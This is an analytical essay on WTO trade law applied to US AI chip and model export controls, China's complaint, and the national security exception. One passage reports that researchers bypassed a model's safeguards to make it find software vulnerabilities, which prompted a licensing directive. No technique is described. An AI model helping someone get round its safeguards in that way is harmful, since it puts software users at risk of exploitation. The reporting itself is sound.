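Article XI:1 also forbids restrictions on the "exportation or sale for export" of goods bound for another member, whether through quotas, export licences or "other measures". The complainant does not have to show that one country is treated worse than another, so a state that bans exports of a chip to every country still breaches Article XI:1. The words "sale for export" also cover a rule that stops the seller from signing an export contract.

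Article I requires a comparison between destinations, because it applies most-favoured-nation treatment to "all rules and formalities" connected with exporting. If exporters to Brazil must file a form that exporters to Japan need not, Brazil can complain under Article I even if officials approve every form the same day. Brazil would have little to complain about under Article XI:1, because automatic licensing is not a restriction.

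Article XI:1 does not cover export taxes because it excludes "duties, taxes or other charges". Malaysia could tax server exports at 50 per cent without breaching the article, but limiting exports to 10,000 servers a year would breach it. Few governments have agreed to cap their export taxes, though Article I requires the same rate for every destination. A buyer can still choose to pay an export tax, but a high enough tax stops trade as effectively as a ban, and Article XI:1 sets no rate at which a tax becomes a restriction.

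Governments tried to close this gap after the Arab oil embargo of the 1970s. They negotiated over access to raw materials but agreed only to reassess the export rules later, as Jaffe (2026) recounts in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. He quotes a leading trade law casebook that gives the freedom to tax exports as a major reason commentators doubt that GATT effectively controls export restrictions.

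### China's quotas on raw materials and rare earths

China is an exception, because when it joined the WTO in 2001 it promised to abolish nearly all its export duties. In *China – Raw Materials*, the United States, the European Union and Mexico challenged its export duties and quotas on materials such as bauxite, coke and zinc. The duties broke China's accession promise, not GATT itself. In 2012 the Appellate Body held that China could not justify the duties under the general exceptions in Article XX of GATT, because the promise did not refer to that article.

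The quotas breached Article XI:1. China defended its quota on one type of bauxite under Article XI:2(a), which allows a government to restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of an essential product. The defence failed because the quota had been in place for about ten years and had no end date. China also relied on the exception for conserving natural resources, but had not shown that it was restricting its own production or consumption at the same time.

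*China – Rare Earths* (2014) concerned export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, several of which are used in electronics. China again defended its quotas as conservation measures, and again lost. The panel found that they served industrial policy by limiting what foreign manufacturers could buy while securing supply for domestic ones. A state that capped chip exports to keep its own AI developers supplied would probably lose for the same reason.

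### How the US chip controls work

American controls on chips work through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the products it controls, and an exporter must check the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The rules have changed several times:

- **October 2022.** The Bureau required licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment bound for China, normally with a presumption that it would refuse them. It also restricted what Americans could do to help Chinese chip factories. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, a chip made abroad with American technology needs an American licence too.
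- **November 2023.** The licence requirement became worldwide for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as limiting China's ability to modernise its military.
- **January 2025.** The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies had preferential access, arms-embargoed countries faced near-total restriction, and the rest had caps on the computing power they could import. It also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including some produced abroad with American chips, but not weights that anyone could download (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to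 Protect AI*).
- **May 2025.** The Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the Diffusion Rule, before its main obligations took effect. This left some doubt about the 2023 rule on headquarters. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that the requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
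- **January 2026.** The Bureau replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the Nvidia H200 and similar or weaker chips going to China, subject to conditions.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the Bureau filed it for public inspection. It formally removes the Diffusion Rule and adds two controls, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. One covers chips for data centres that supply compute, directly or through an intermediary, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It applies above a combined processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s, according to 박's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (2026). There is an exception for some commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

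The other requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

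The Diffusion Rule would have been the easiest of these rules to challenge. It capped the computing power a country could import from the United States, which is a quota on American exports, and its tiers openly favoured some members over others.

Under the November rule, an American-owned data centre in Malaysia can buy chips without a licence, but a Malaysian-owned one next door cannot. Article III does not apply to this difference, though Malaysia would naturally call it protection for American business. Article I does not prohibit treating owners differently when the chips are going to the same country. Malaysia can instead complain under Article XI:1 that the licence restricts exports to it, and under Article I that chips for a locally owned centre in Japan need no such licence.

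The headquarters test also weakens an Article I claim by China. Article I compares products by the country they are "destined for", and a chip for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany is destined for Germany. Article XI:1 still covers restrictions on that chip, because Germany is also a WTO member.

### China's complaint at the WTO

China requested consultations with the United States in December 2022, the first formal step in a WTO dispute. The case, DS615, is pending and has not gone to a panel. China has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. It alleges that Washington uses export controls on civilian goods to preserve its technological lead, and contrasts the 2,800 items on the American control list with about 1,800 under international control arrangements. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*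 lists the provisions that China invokes.

| Provision | China's allegation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GATT Article I:1 | Exporters face stricter rules for China than for other members | No panel has applied the article to security-based export controls |
| GATT Article XI:1 | The controls restrict exports to China | Whether "export licences" include security licences |
| GATT Article X:1 | The United States told some chip companies to apply for licences before it published the 2022 rule | The duty to publish covers only rules "of general application" |
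| GATT Article X:3 | Officials do not administer the rules uniformly, impartially and reasonably | The article concerns how officials apply a rule, not what is in it |
| Article 2 of the agreement on investment measures | The controls are investment measures that breach Article XI | China must show that rules on exporters are investment measures |
| Article 28 of the agreement on intellectual property | The controls stop patent owners from transferring or licensing patents | Patents are published, and the controls mostly concern unpublished know-how |
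| GATS Article VI | Limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chip makers are unreasonable and lack a proper review procedure | Part of the article applies only to services that the United States has listed |

China needs the last two claims because GATT protects trade in products. If the United States bars an American engineer from advising a Shanghai factory, or a company from emailing it a design, Article XI:1 may not help China, since no product has left the country. China did not invoke Article XIII, although it would have suited the facts well. That article requires a state that restricts exports to one member to restrict them similarly to all others.

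The United States answers that its measures protect national security and that WTO panels cannot review them, a defence the next section covers.

### Is the basic breach a close call?

Governments and trade lawyers have usually gone straight to the security exception, assuming it settles the matter. Jaffe asks whether the controls breach Articles I and XI at all, and calls it a "surprisingly close call".

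Jaffe finds no ruling under Article I on export controls of this kind. Western governments were coordinating controls on exports to the Soviet bloc around the time they set up GATT, which gives the practice a presumption of legitimacy. When Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences in 1949, the members rejected the challenge 17 to 1 on the basis of the exceptions, without examining Article I. South Korea made a similar claim against Japan in 2019 but withdrew it in 2023. Jaffe also points out that nobody invoked Article I against China's rare earth quotas.

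The last point is weak. China's quotas limited its total exports and did not favour particular countries, so Article I had little to do with them. The 1949 vote does not show that the American licences complied with Article I either, because the members chose not to decide. Requiring a licence for one destination but not another is hard to describe as equal treatment.

His more interesting argument is that the United States could read "export licences" in Article XI:1 as licences that distribute shares of a quota, since the article's purpose was to replace quotas with tariffs. In the rare earths dispute, the complainants challenged China's quotas under Article XI:1 but challenged its conditions on who could export, such as a minimum registered capital, under its accession promises. That might suggest they did not think Article XI:1 covered such conditions.

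But there is a good deal of authority on the other side:

- In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had breached Article XI:1 by taking up to three months to issue export licences for semiconductors.
- In 1999 a panel held that any discretionary import licence is a restriction, because officials may refuse it.
- WTO members must notify "all" their quantitative restrictions and name the provision that justifies each one. The WTO's guidance lists the security exception among the possible justifications, which would be pointless if security controls did not breach Article XI:1.

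A licence with a presumption of refusal is close to a ban, and case-by-case review is still discretionary, so a panel would very probably find a breach.

Jaffe infers from *China – Raw Materials* that the United States could avoid a finding of breach if its licensing criteria are clear and its security defence is sound. The panel there accepted that a licence may be lawful if it only implements a restriction that another provision justifies, such as the security exception, and adds no restriction of its own. China's licences failed because officials could demand an unspecified number of "other" documents.

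This does not show that the basic breach is doubtful. If the licence is lawful only because the security exception justifies the restriction, the restriction would be unlawful without that exception. The Appellate Body also set aside the panel's findings on licensing because the complainants had not stated that claim clearly enough. Jaffe is right that no tribunal has decided the question, but for Article XI:1 the uncertainty is mostly about the exception.

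### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

The hardest case for this scheme involves models instead of chips. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to the company requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model.

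The requirement covered exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also covered "deemed exports", the American legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so it applied to foreign nationals living in America, including those employed by Anthropic. Commerce threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

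The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Commerce relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence because of the risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these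 grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an "export" under American law. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on all access to it. Controls on weights fit the law best, but API users never receive the weights. He notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover it.

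Commerce could answer that access gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is sceptical. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national that program as a deemed export.

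On 26 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster reports of misuse and more joint research. A customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

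### Which parts of the directive act at the border?

American law classifies all of these transactions as exports, but that does not determine how trade law classifies them. China's decrees called its charge on car parts a customs duty, but the Appellate Body classified it as an internal charge. The transactions the directive covers therefore have to be separated according to what moves and where.

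| Transaction | Where the control acts | Good or service | Most plausible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ships weights abroad on a disk | At the border | Good | GATT Article XI:1 |
| Anthropic sends weights abroad as a file | Across the border, but not through customs | Unsettled | GATT Article XI:1, if the file is a good |
| A company in Paris uses the API | Across the border | Service | Very little |
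| A London bank's New York branch uses the API | Inside the United States | Service | GATS national treatment |
| A French student in Boston uses the API | Inside the United States | Service | None |

GATS has no equivalent of GATT Article XI:1 for exported services. Its rules on market access, national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment protect services and suppliers "of any other Member", so they don't protect the company in Paris, which is a customer of an American supplier, Anthropic. Whether a model offered through an API is a good or a service may therefore decide an export control case. If it is a service, a state can cut off foreign customers almost freely, but if it is a good, cutting them off breaches Article XI:1 unless an exception applies.

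The New York branch has a better claim because it is a foreign supplier. The directive covered companies incorporated outside the United States, so the bank's branch needed a licence while an American bank in the same city did not. If the United States has listed the branch's services without limits, the directive treats a foreign supplier less favourably inside the American market. It is in substance an internal rule, although it takes the form of an export control. Anthropic's decision to switch the models off for everyone would weaken the claim in practice, because the American bank lost access too.

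The student has no claim under either treaty because they are a customer, not a product or a supplier. An employee of Anthropic also has no claim, because GATS does not regulate access to a country's job market.

The directive gave allies no special treatment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. But Article I requires equal treatment of all foreign countries. If Commerce had exempted Britain and Japan, and the models counted as goods, every other member would have had an extra claim.

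China's complaint about unpublished rules is relevant here too, because Commerce sent the letter privately and the public learned its full terms from the press. The United States could argue that a letter to one company is not a rule of general application. A complainant could cite a 1996 WTO panel report on underwear, which treated an American restriction aimed at a single country as general because it affected an unidentified number of traders. Anthropic had many foreign customers, but the complaint about publication also works only if the model is a good.

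### Remote access and transfers inside another country

The November rule on data centres has a similar aim to the June directive. It is meant to keep Chinese companies from using American technology remotely, but it does so by controlling chips. Requiring a licence before a data centre in Malaysia can receive them restricts the export of a product destined for Malaysia, so Article XI:1 applies.

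Although China is the target, Malaysia is the obvious complainant, because a Malaysian company would have supplied the service that the Chinese customer loses, and GATS gives customers little protection. China itself could still bring the claim about chips, because WTO tribunals do not require that the complainant's own exports or imports have suffered. In 1997, for example, the United States won a case about bananas even though it exported hardly any.

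The bill on remote access could change this. If the United States allowed unrestricted chip exports to Malaysia but barred American cloud companies from renting the chips to Chinese customers, it would be restricting a service supplied by its own companies, and neither Article XI:1 nor the main GATS duties would apply. The Chinese customer would be no better off, but the measure would be much harder to challenge.

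Transfers within a foreign country are also an awkward case, because the chips do not cross a border. Suppose a Malaysian company needs a licence from Washington to sell its American chips to another company in Kuala Lumpur. If the chips came from the United States, the limit on resale is best seen as a condition of the original export. The panel on Brazilian tyres treated fines on selling and storing imported retreaded tyres as part of the import ban, and a panel could reason the same way about exports.

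That reasoning is harder to apply if the chips went straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia. The United States controls them only because the factory used American technology. Article XI:1 does not expressly limit its ban on export restrictions to exports from the restricting state's own territory, so it may cover American limits on sales from Taiwan to Malaysia. Limits on a later resale within Kuala Lumpur fit the wording less well, because that resale is neither an export nor a "sale for export".

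A panel would almost certainly read Article III as a duty that Malaysia, rather than the United States, owes on the Malaysian market. Read literally, the article might also cover the American control, because the Taiwanese chip is an import in Malaysia, American law affects its internal sale there, and a chip made in Malaysia without American technology faces no such control. But Article III is about governments that protect their own producers, and the United States gains nothing by favouring Malaysian chips over Taiwanese ones.

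## The national security exception

In January 2023 the United States answered China's complaint about US chip controls with a short letter. It agreed to talks but called national security issues "political matters not susceptible to review" at the WTO, and claimed the right to decide for itself what its security requires. Jaffe reports that it relied on GATT Article XXI and the equivalent articles in GATS (Article XIV *bis*) and the WTO agreement on intellectual property (Article 73). If the United States is right, it doesn't matter whether the controls breach GATT Articles I and XI.

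### The wording of Article XXI(b)

Under Article XXI(b), GATT does not stop a member from taking action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall under one of three paragraphs:

- Paragraph (i) covers action relating to fissionable materials, such as the uranium in nuclear weapons, and the materials they come from.
- Paragraph (ii) covers action relating to traffic in weapons. It extends to traffic in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
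- Paragraph (iii) covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The GATS version of paragraph (ii) refers to services that provision a military establishment, which could matter for cloud computing and access to models.

Article XXI has no equivalent of the opening words of Article XX, although an early draft had one. The February 1947 draft listed the health and security exceptions together, subject to a ban on disguised restrictions. A few months later the United States proposed moving the security exceptions to a separate article, which did not include the ban.

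### Whether each state judges for itself

The American case starts from the words "which it considers" in Article XXI(b). Article XX has no such words, so the drafters presumably meant to give governments more freedom in Article XXI. The United States reads the words as applying to the rest of Article XXI(b), so that a state also decides for itself whether there is an emergency or whether goods supply an army.

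There are also practical arguments against review. Trade specialists on a panel have no legal standard for judging what a country needs to be safe. They may also lack the facts, because Article XXI(a) lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. And a government that believes it is in danger will probably ignore a ruling against it, which could hurt the WTO more than the government. Pinchis-Paulsen, in *The Making of the GATT Security Exception*, quotes a warning that review would threaten "even the viability of the WTO as a whole".

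A WTO panel first rejected the American reading in *Russia* (2019), a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. The panel accepted that the grammar of the exception allows several readings, but it pointed out that the list of circumstances limits a government's discretion only if someone else can check whether they exist. Whether there is a war and whether a government acted during it are questions of fact. If a state could exempt itself merely by invoking Article XXI, its GATT obligations would depend on its own will.

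The drafting history is awkward for Washington. In July 1947 the War Department's representative wanted each member to have the power to interpret the exception for itself, but the American delegation voted the idea down because other countries might abuse it. An American delegate then told the conference that the exception must not be so broad that it allowed "measures which really have a commercial purpose". When Australia asked whether the ordinary dispute procedures would apply, the delegate said they would.

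The panels have the better argument, since a list that states may apply as they like would not limit any state. Every later panel has agreed with this view. But the Appellate Body has never ruled on the point. The United States appealed the two reports that went against it in 2022, and because the Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeals, neither report binds the United States.

### The 1949 vote

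For seventy years, the closest thing to a precedent on the national security exception was a GATT vote in June 1949. In 1948 the United States had licensed most exports to Western Europe fairly freely and restricted those to Eastern Europe. Czechoslovakia complained, and the members rejected the complaint. The WTO's *Article XXI*, a database entry on the case, records 17 votes against Czechoslovakia, one in favour (its own), three abstentions and two absences.

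Russia cited the case in its dispute with Ukraine as evidence that the WTO has no authority over security measures. The record gives this claim limited support. The members voted on whether the United States had failed to carry out its obligations, which is a kind of review. The United States also defended its controls on the facts, calling them "highly selective" and saying it had no wish to refuse goods meant for peaceful use. The delegates of Cuba and Pakistan argued that Article XXI overrode Article I, but the members adopted no reasoned interpretation, and a vote among governments early in the Cold War is weak evidence of what the treaty means.

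### Four panel reports

Panels have ruled on the security exception in four sets of disputes, all under paragraph (iii) or its equivalent. Their definitions of an emergency have differed.

| Dispute | Measure | What counts as an emergency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state | Russia won |
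| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights (2020) | Obstacles to Qatari legal claims, and a refusal to prosecute piracy | An exceptional and serious crisis between states | Saudi Arabia won on the first measure and lost on the second |
| US – Steel and Aluminium (2022) | Import duties | A situation comparable to war in its effect on international relations | The United States lost |
| US – Origin Marking (2022) | A rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China" | A breakdown or near-breakdown in relations | The United States lost |

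The panel in the Russian case readily found an emergency, citing two United Nations resolutions and other countries' sanctions against Russia, and thought it irrelevant who had caused the conflict. It set out two further requirements. First, the government must identify an essential security interest, meaning one that concerns the basic functions of a state, such as protecting its people from external threats. Each state chooses its interests, but it must do so in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security interests. Second, the measure must be plausible as protection. It fails only if it is "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that nobody could believe the government adopted it to protect that interest. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more fully the government must explain itself.

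Saudi Arabia had cut diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, and the panel accepted this as an emergency. Measures that kept Qatari companies from enforcing their rights in Saudi Arabia fitted the policy of ending contact with Qataris. Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute large-scale piracy of a Qatari network's broadcasts did not fit it, because prosecuting the pirates required no contact with Qataris. The piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries.

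In the steel dispute, the United States blamed global excess production capacity for weakening industries that its defence depends on. The panel did not think this grave enough for the exception to apply. In the dispute over labels, the United States relied on China's repression in Hong Kong. The panel acknowledged international concern, but found that the United States and Hong Kong still traded and maintained relations. It also held that a state alone judges what is necessary for its essential interests, so the panel did not need to review good faith. Kim, in *Chip Security*, rightly criticises the inconsistency between the reports, since "heightened tension" is a much lower bar than a near-breakdown in relations.

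The order of analysis has also changed. The Russian panel considered the exception before the alleged breaches, while later panels first decided whether there was a breach. A panel on chip controls would probably do the same, and so would have to rule on Articles I and XI.

### Dual-use chips and civilian buyers

Paragraph (ii) is the more promising ground for the United States because it does not require an emergency, though no panel has applied it. The panel on origin marking remarked that the paragraph refers to an area of activity, not to a situation of particular gravity.

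AI chips are dual-use products, with both civilian and military uses, and are not normally weapons in themselves. The United States would therefore have to connect its controls to traffic that supplies a military establishment. Suppose an American company sells chips to a Chinese online shop that uses them to recommend products. Neither side is trading in order to supply an army. On a strict reading, the sale falls outside paragraph (ii), because the text refers to the purpose of the traffic, not to what somebody could do with the goods. Czechoslovakia made a similar argument in 1949, saying that practically everything may add to a country's "war potential" but that GATT refers only to military establishments.

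The United States has a good reply. The drafters added "directly or indirectly" in August 1947, and those words can cover goods that reach an army through a civilian buyer. A control also only needs to "relate to" military supply. The panel in the Russia case read that phrase to require a close and genuine relationship between the end and the means. A limit on civilian sales could meet this standard if officials cannot tell which buyers will pass chips on to the military. Jaffe cites a Reuters report from January 2024 that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. Kim also reads the drafting history as giving the exporting state some deference in judging whether its goods supply an army.

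Ikeda (2023) proposes a middle course, which Jaffe finds persuasive. A panel would consider how likely the product is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive and how widely used it is, and whether the state invoking the exception faces military tension. Chips built to military specifications could count as "implements of war". For commercial chips, the state would need evidence about where they go.

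On this test, the United States has a strong case for controlling sales of its best chips to buyers in China. Its case is weaker for the November 2026 rule on remote access, because the chips stay in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The United States would have to show that Chinese customers rent the computing power for military work, or that the chips are likely to be diverted. The rule's exception for some commercial recommendation systems helps, because it shows an effort to separate civilian from military uses.

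The June 2026 letter that cut off all foreign access to two Anthropic models would be much harder to defend. It covered users such as a London bank's New York branch, which is not a military establishment, and there was no breakdown in relations with Britain. Commerce had cited a risk involving the military intelligence services of certain countries, but its order applied to foreign persons everywhere. The best argument for the order is that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so a narrower one might not have worked.

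### Whether US–China rivalry is an emergency

The United States could also invoke paragraph (iii) by citing its tensions with China. Kim points out that in 2023 alone a Chinese spy balloon crossed American territory, Xi Jinping said that China was preparing for war, and senior US Air Force figures predicted that the two countries might be fighting by 2025. These events might well count as heightened tension or latent armed conflict under the Russian panel's definition.

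The tension between the United States and China probably does not meet the tests that WTO panels set in 2022 for an "emergency in international relations". The two countries still trade on a huge scale and have embassies in each other's capitals. In a November 2025 deal, the United States paused for one year a rule extending its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and China eased some of its controls on critical minerals. Governments whose relations have nearly broken down do not usually make such deals.

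Predictions about the exception have been unreliable. Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, thought the situation in Hong Kong was likely to be serious enough to justify restrictions on AI technology, but the panel on origin marking later decided that it was not.

The United States objects that these rulings allow a government to act only after a crisis has begun. At a WTO meeting in January 2023, it said that states must anticipate security threats and not just react to them. This is a serious objection in the case of chips, because keeping them from a rival's weapons designers does little good once the weapons exist. But paragraph (ii) already deals with much of the problem. It contains no words like "in time of", so a government may restrict military supplies in peacetime, and a panel does not have to call a long rivalry an emergency to let states prepare for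 war.

### Technological leadership and good faith

China argues that the United States is misusing the exception. Its complaint quotes an American export-control law on maintaining "leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing.

China would have a strong case if leadership were the only aim, because a commercial lead is a trade interest. But the same law treats leadership as a requirement of national security, and officials have also given military reasons. In 2024 an assistant secretary of commerce, Matthew Axelrod, said that new controls would impede China's military modernisation, its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and its ability to repress human rights. The Russian test does not require security to be the only motive, and a rule that keeps powerful chips from a military rival is plausible as a security measure. Jaffe expects the United States to pass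 this stage, noting that no panel has yet rejected a government's stated security interest.

The American government's recent conduct may be better evidence for China than the wording of the law. President Trump offered to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the price, but such a payment would not make a dangerous chip safer. The pause of the ownership rule also suggests that Washington will trade security controls for economic concessions. The United States could answer that it deals with the danger by vetting the customers, whatever it charges. A panel would probably accept this for the chips that remain under stricter control. If it followed the panel on origin marking, it would not examine the question at all.

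China has its own reasons not to argue for a narrow reading of the exception. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, citing their potential military uses, and it would need paragraph (ii) to defend such a ban. As a third party in the Russian dispute, it argued that panels may review a government's use of the exception but should do so with "extreme caution".

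Jaffe thinks the success of the American defence is somewhere between likely and a close call. That seems fair for the controls as a whole, though the odds may differ from one rule to another.

### Domestic rules against catastrophic risks

The security exception can cover more than export controls, and none of the four panel disputes involved one. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* points out that the text limits when a government may act but leaves it a wide choice of instruments, including tariffs and import bans. The American duty on advanced chips could therefore qualify in principle. But it was imposed under Section 232, the same law as the steel duties, and the panel report on those duties is a discouraging precedent.

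A domestic safety rule could also qualify for the exception. Suppose a country bans AI models that would help a novice make a biological weapon, or that might escape human control. The government should have little trouble naming an essential security interest, because protecting the population from a catastrophe is close to the core of what a state does. It would have more difficulty showing that the ban fits one of the circumstances the exception lists.

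| Domestic rule | Best available ground | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign chips in equipment for the armed forces | Paragraph (ii), because the goods supply a military establishment | Good |
| No models from a country with which relations have collapsed | Paragraph (iii) | Good while the crisis lasts |
| No models that help people enrich uranium | Paragraph (i) | Arguable, if the rule relates closely enough to the material |
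| No models that help terrorists make biological weapons | Article XXI(c), on duties under the United Nations Charter | Arguable |
| A permanent licence to guard against loss of control | None that fits well | Poor |

A permanent licensing requirement has two problems under paragraph (iii). Lawmakers adopt it before any disaster, so they are not acting "in time of" an emergency. A model that escapes its developer's control may also have no connection with a quarrel between states. Kim describes a similar criticism by the legal scholar Heath, who argues that panels have neglected "actorless" threats such as pandemics and climate change. Kim applies the exception to the CHIPS Act, the American law subsidising domestic chip factories, and expects the defence to fail because a shortage is not an emergency in international relations.

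The panel on origin marking declined to hold that an emergency must always involve military interests. If an AI system caused a deadly attack abroad and governments began to blame one another, an order to shut down similar models could well qualify for the exception. Once the crisis had passed, the government would have to lift the order or find another justification.

For terrorism, Article XXI(c) may work better. It protects action a state takes "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain peace and security. Shang and Du suggest using it for sanctions against AI that violates human rights, because the Charter commits states to promoting those rights. This seems too broad, since many humane policies could qualify on that basis. A narrower argument exists for biological weapons. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have laws against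 terrorists and other non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government could present its ban on dangerous models as one of those laws, though it would still have to show that the ban serves that duty. The resolution does not help justify rules aimed at loss of control.

Article XX(b), the general exception for protecting life and health, is therefore the more natural defence for most safety rules, even though the government must prove that they are necessary.

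### What stops protectionist use

Suppose a country's relations with its neighbour have collapsed after fighting at the border. It bans all foreign AI models, not just the neighbour's, and two domestic companies take over the market.

The emergency is real, and the ban on the neighbour's models would almost certainly survive. The rest of the ban is more like the Saudi refusal to prosecute piracy, because it harms companies from countries that have no part in the conflict. The government would have to explain how excluding Canadian models protects it from its neighbour. It would fail the good faith test if it said only that domestic developers needed time to grow, but it could well succeed if it said that the neighbour's spies might have tampered with foreign models, since the explanation only has to be plausible. Under Article XX, a complainant could reply that testing the Canadian models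 would solve the problem with less harm to trade, but the panels have not required a government to answer that argument under Article XXI.

Good faith is therefore a weak safeguard against protectionism, and the main safeguard is the list of circumstances. The United States, however, claims the right to judge for itself whether those circumstances exist. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, warns that with unchecked use "the exceptions will become the rules". If governments could judge the circumstances for themselves, one that wanted to shelter its AI industry would only have to declare an emergency.

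Other countries may still have a remedy when a security defence is valid. The American delegate who answered Australia in 1947 said that nobody could call a measure under the security article a violation, but that a member it harmed should be able to seek "redress of some kind". GATT Article XXIII still allows complaints about lawful measures that deny a member benefits it could reasonably have expected. A government that wins such a complaint cannot force the measure's removal but can ask for compensation.

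## How a challenge can be brought while WTO appeals are blocked

Any WTO member can still bring a case against another member's AI rules. Whether a win would have legal force depends on the two governments involved. A government that does not expect an enforceable ruling can apply pressure in several other ways.

### From consultations to retaliation

A case begins with a request for consultations, and the two governments then have 60 days to settle. If they fail, the complainant may ask the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, for a panel. The respondent can refuse once. If the complainant asks again at a later meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including the complainant, agrees to drop it. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States refused Brazil's first request on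 24 November. Brazil may now ask again.

The treaty gives a panel at most nine months to issue its report, but panels rarely meet that deadline. In DS623, China's complaint about American clean-energy tax credits, the report came 22 months after the complaint. Members then adopt the report automatically, unless they all agree not to or one of the parties appeals. An adopted report binds the parties. The loser gets a "reasonable period" to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it doesn't comply by then, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits of equal value.

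Even when a challenge succeeds, the remedy is limited. A government that complies in time owes no compensation for past harm, so an AI developer shut out of a market for three years would recover nothing for those years. Small countries also have little to retaliate with. After Antigua won its gambling case, arbitrators capped its retaliation at $21 million a year, and the United States still did not open its market to Antiguan betting companies.

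### Appeals to an empty court

Three Appellate Body members must hear each appeal, and the last member's term ended in 2020. New appointments require consensus, so a single objection blocks them. In September 2026 the United States objected for the 100th time, as Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported. It objected for the 102nd time on 24 November, when Colombia presented the proposal on behalf of 132 members.

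The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint has some basis, since Regan made a similar criticism of the ruling that a ban on gambling is a "zero quota". Colombia answered that members have a duty to fill Appellate Body vacancies as they arise, even during talks about reform.

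The losing party can still appeal a panel report, and members cannot adopt the report until the appeal is over. An appeal today therefore blocks adoption indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

In DS623, the United States appealed 24 days after the panel ruled. Because appeals are blocked, the October deadline for withdrawing the bonus for American materials passed without legal effect, and China cannot ask to retaliate. Naidu observes that the quality of a government's legal defence hardly matters when it can keep a measure indefinitely in this way. China had also challenged a tax credit for clean vehicles, but dropped that claim after Congress ended the credit in 2025.

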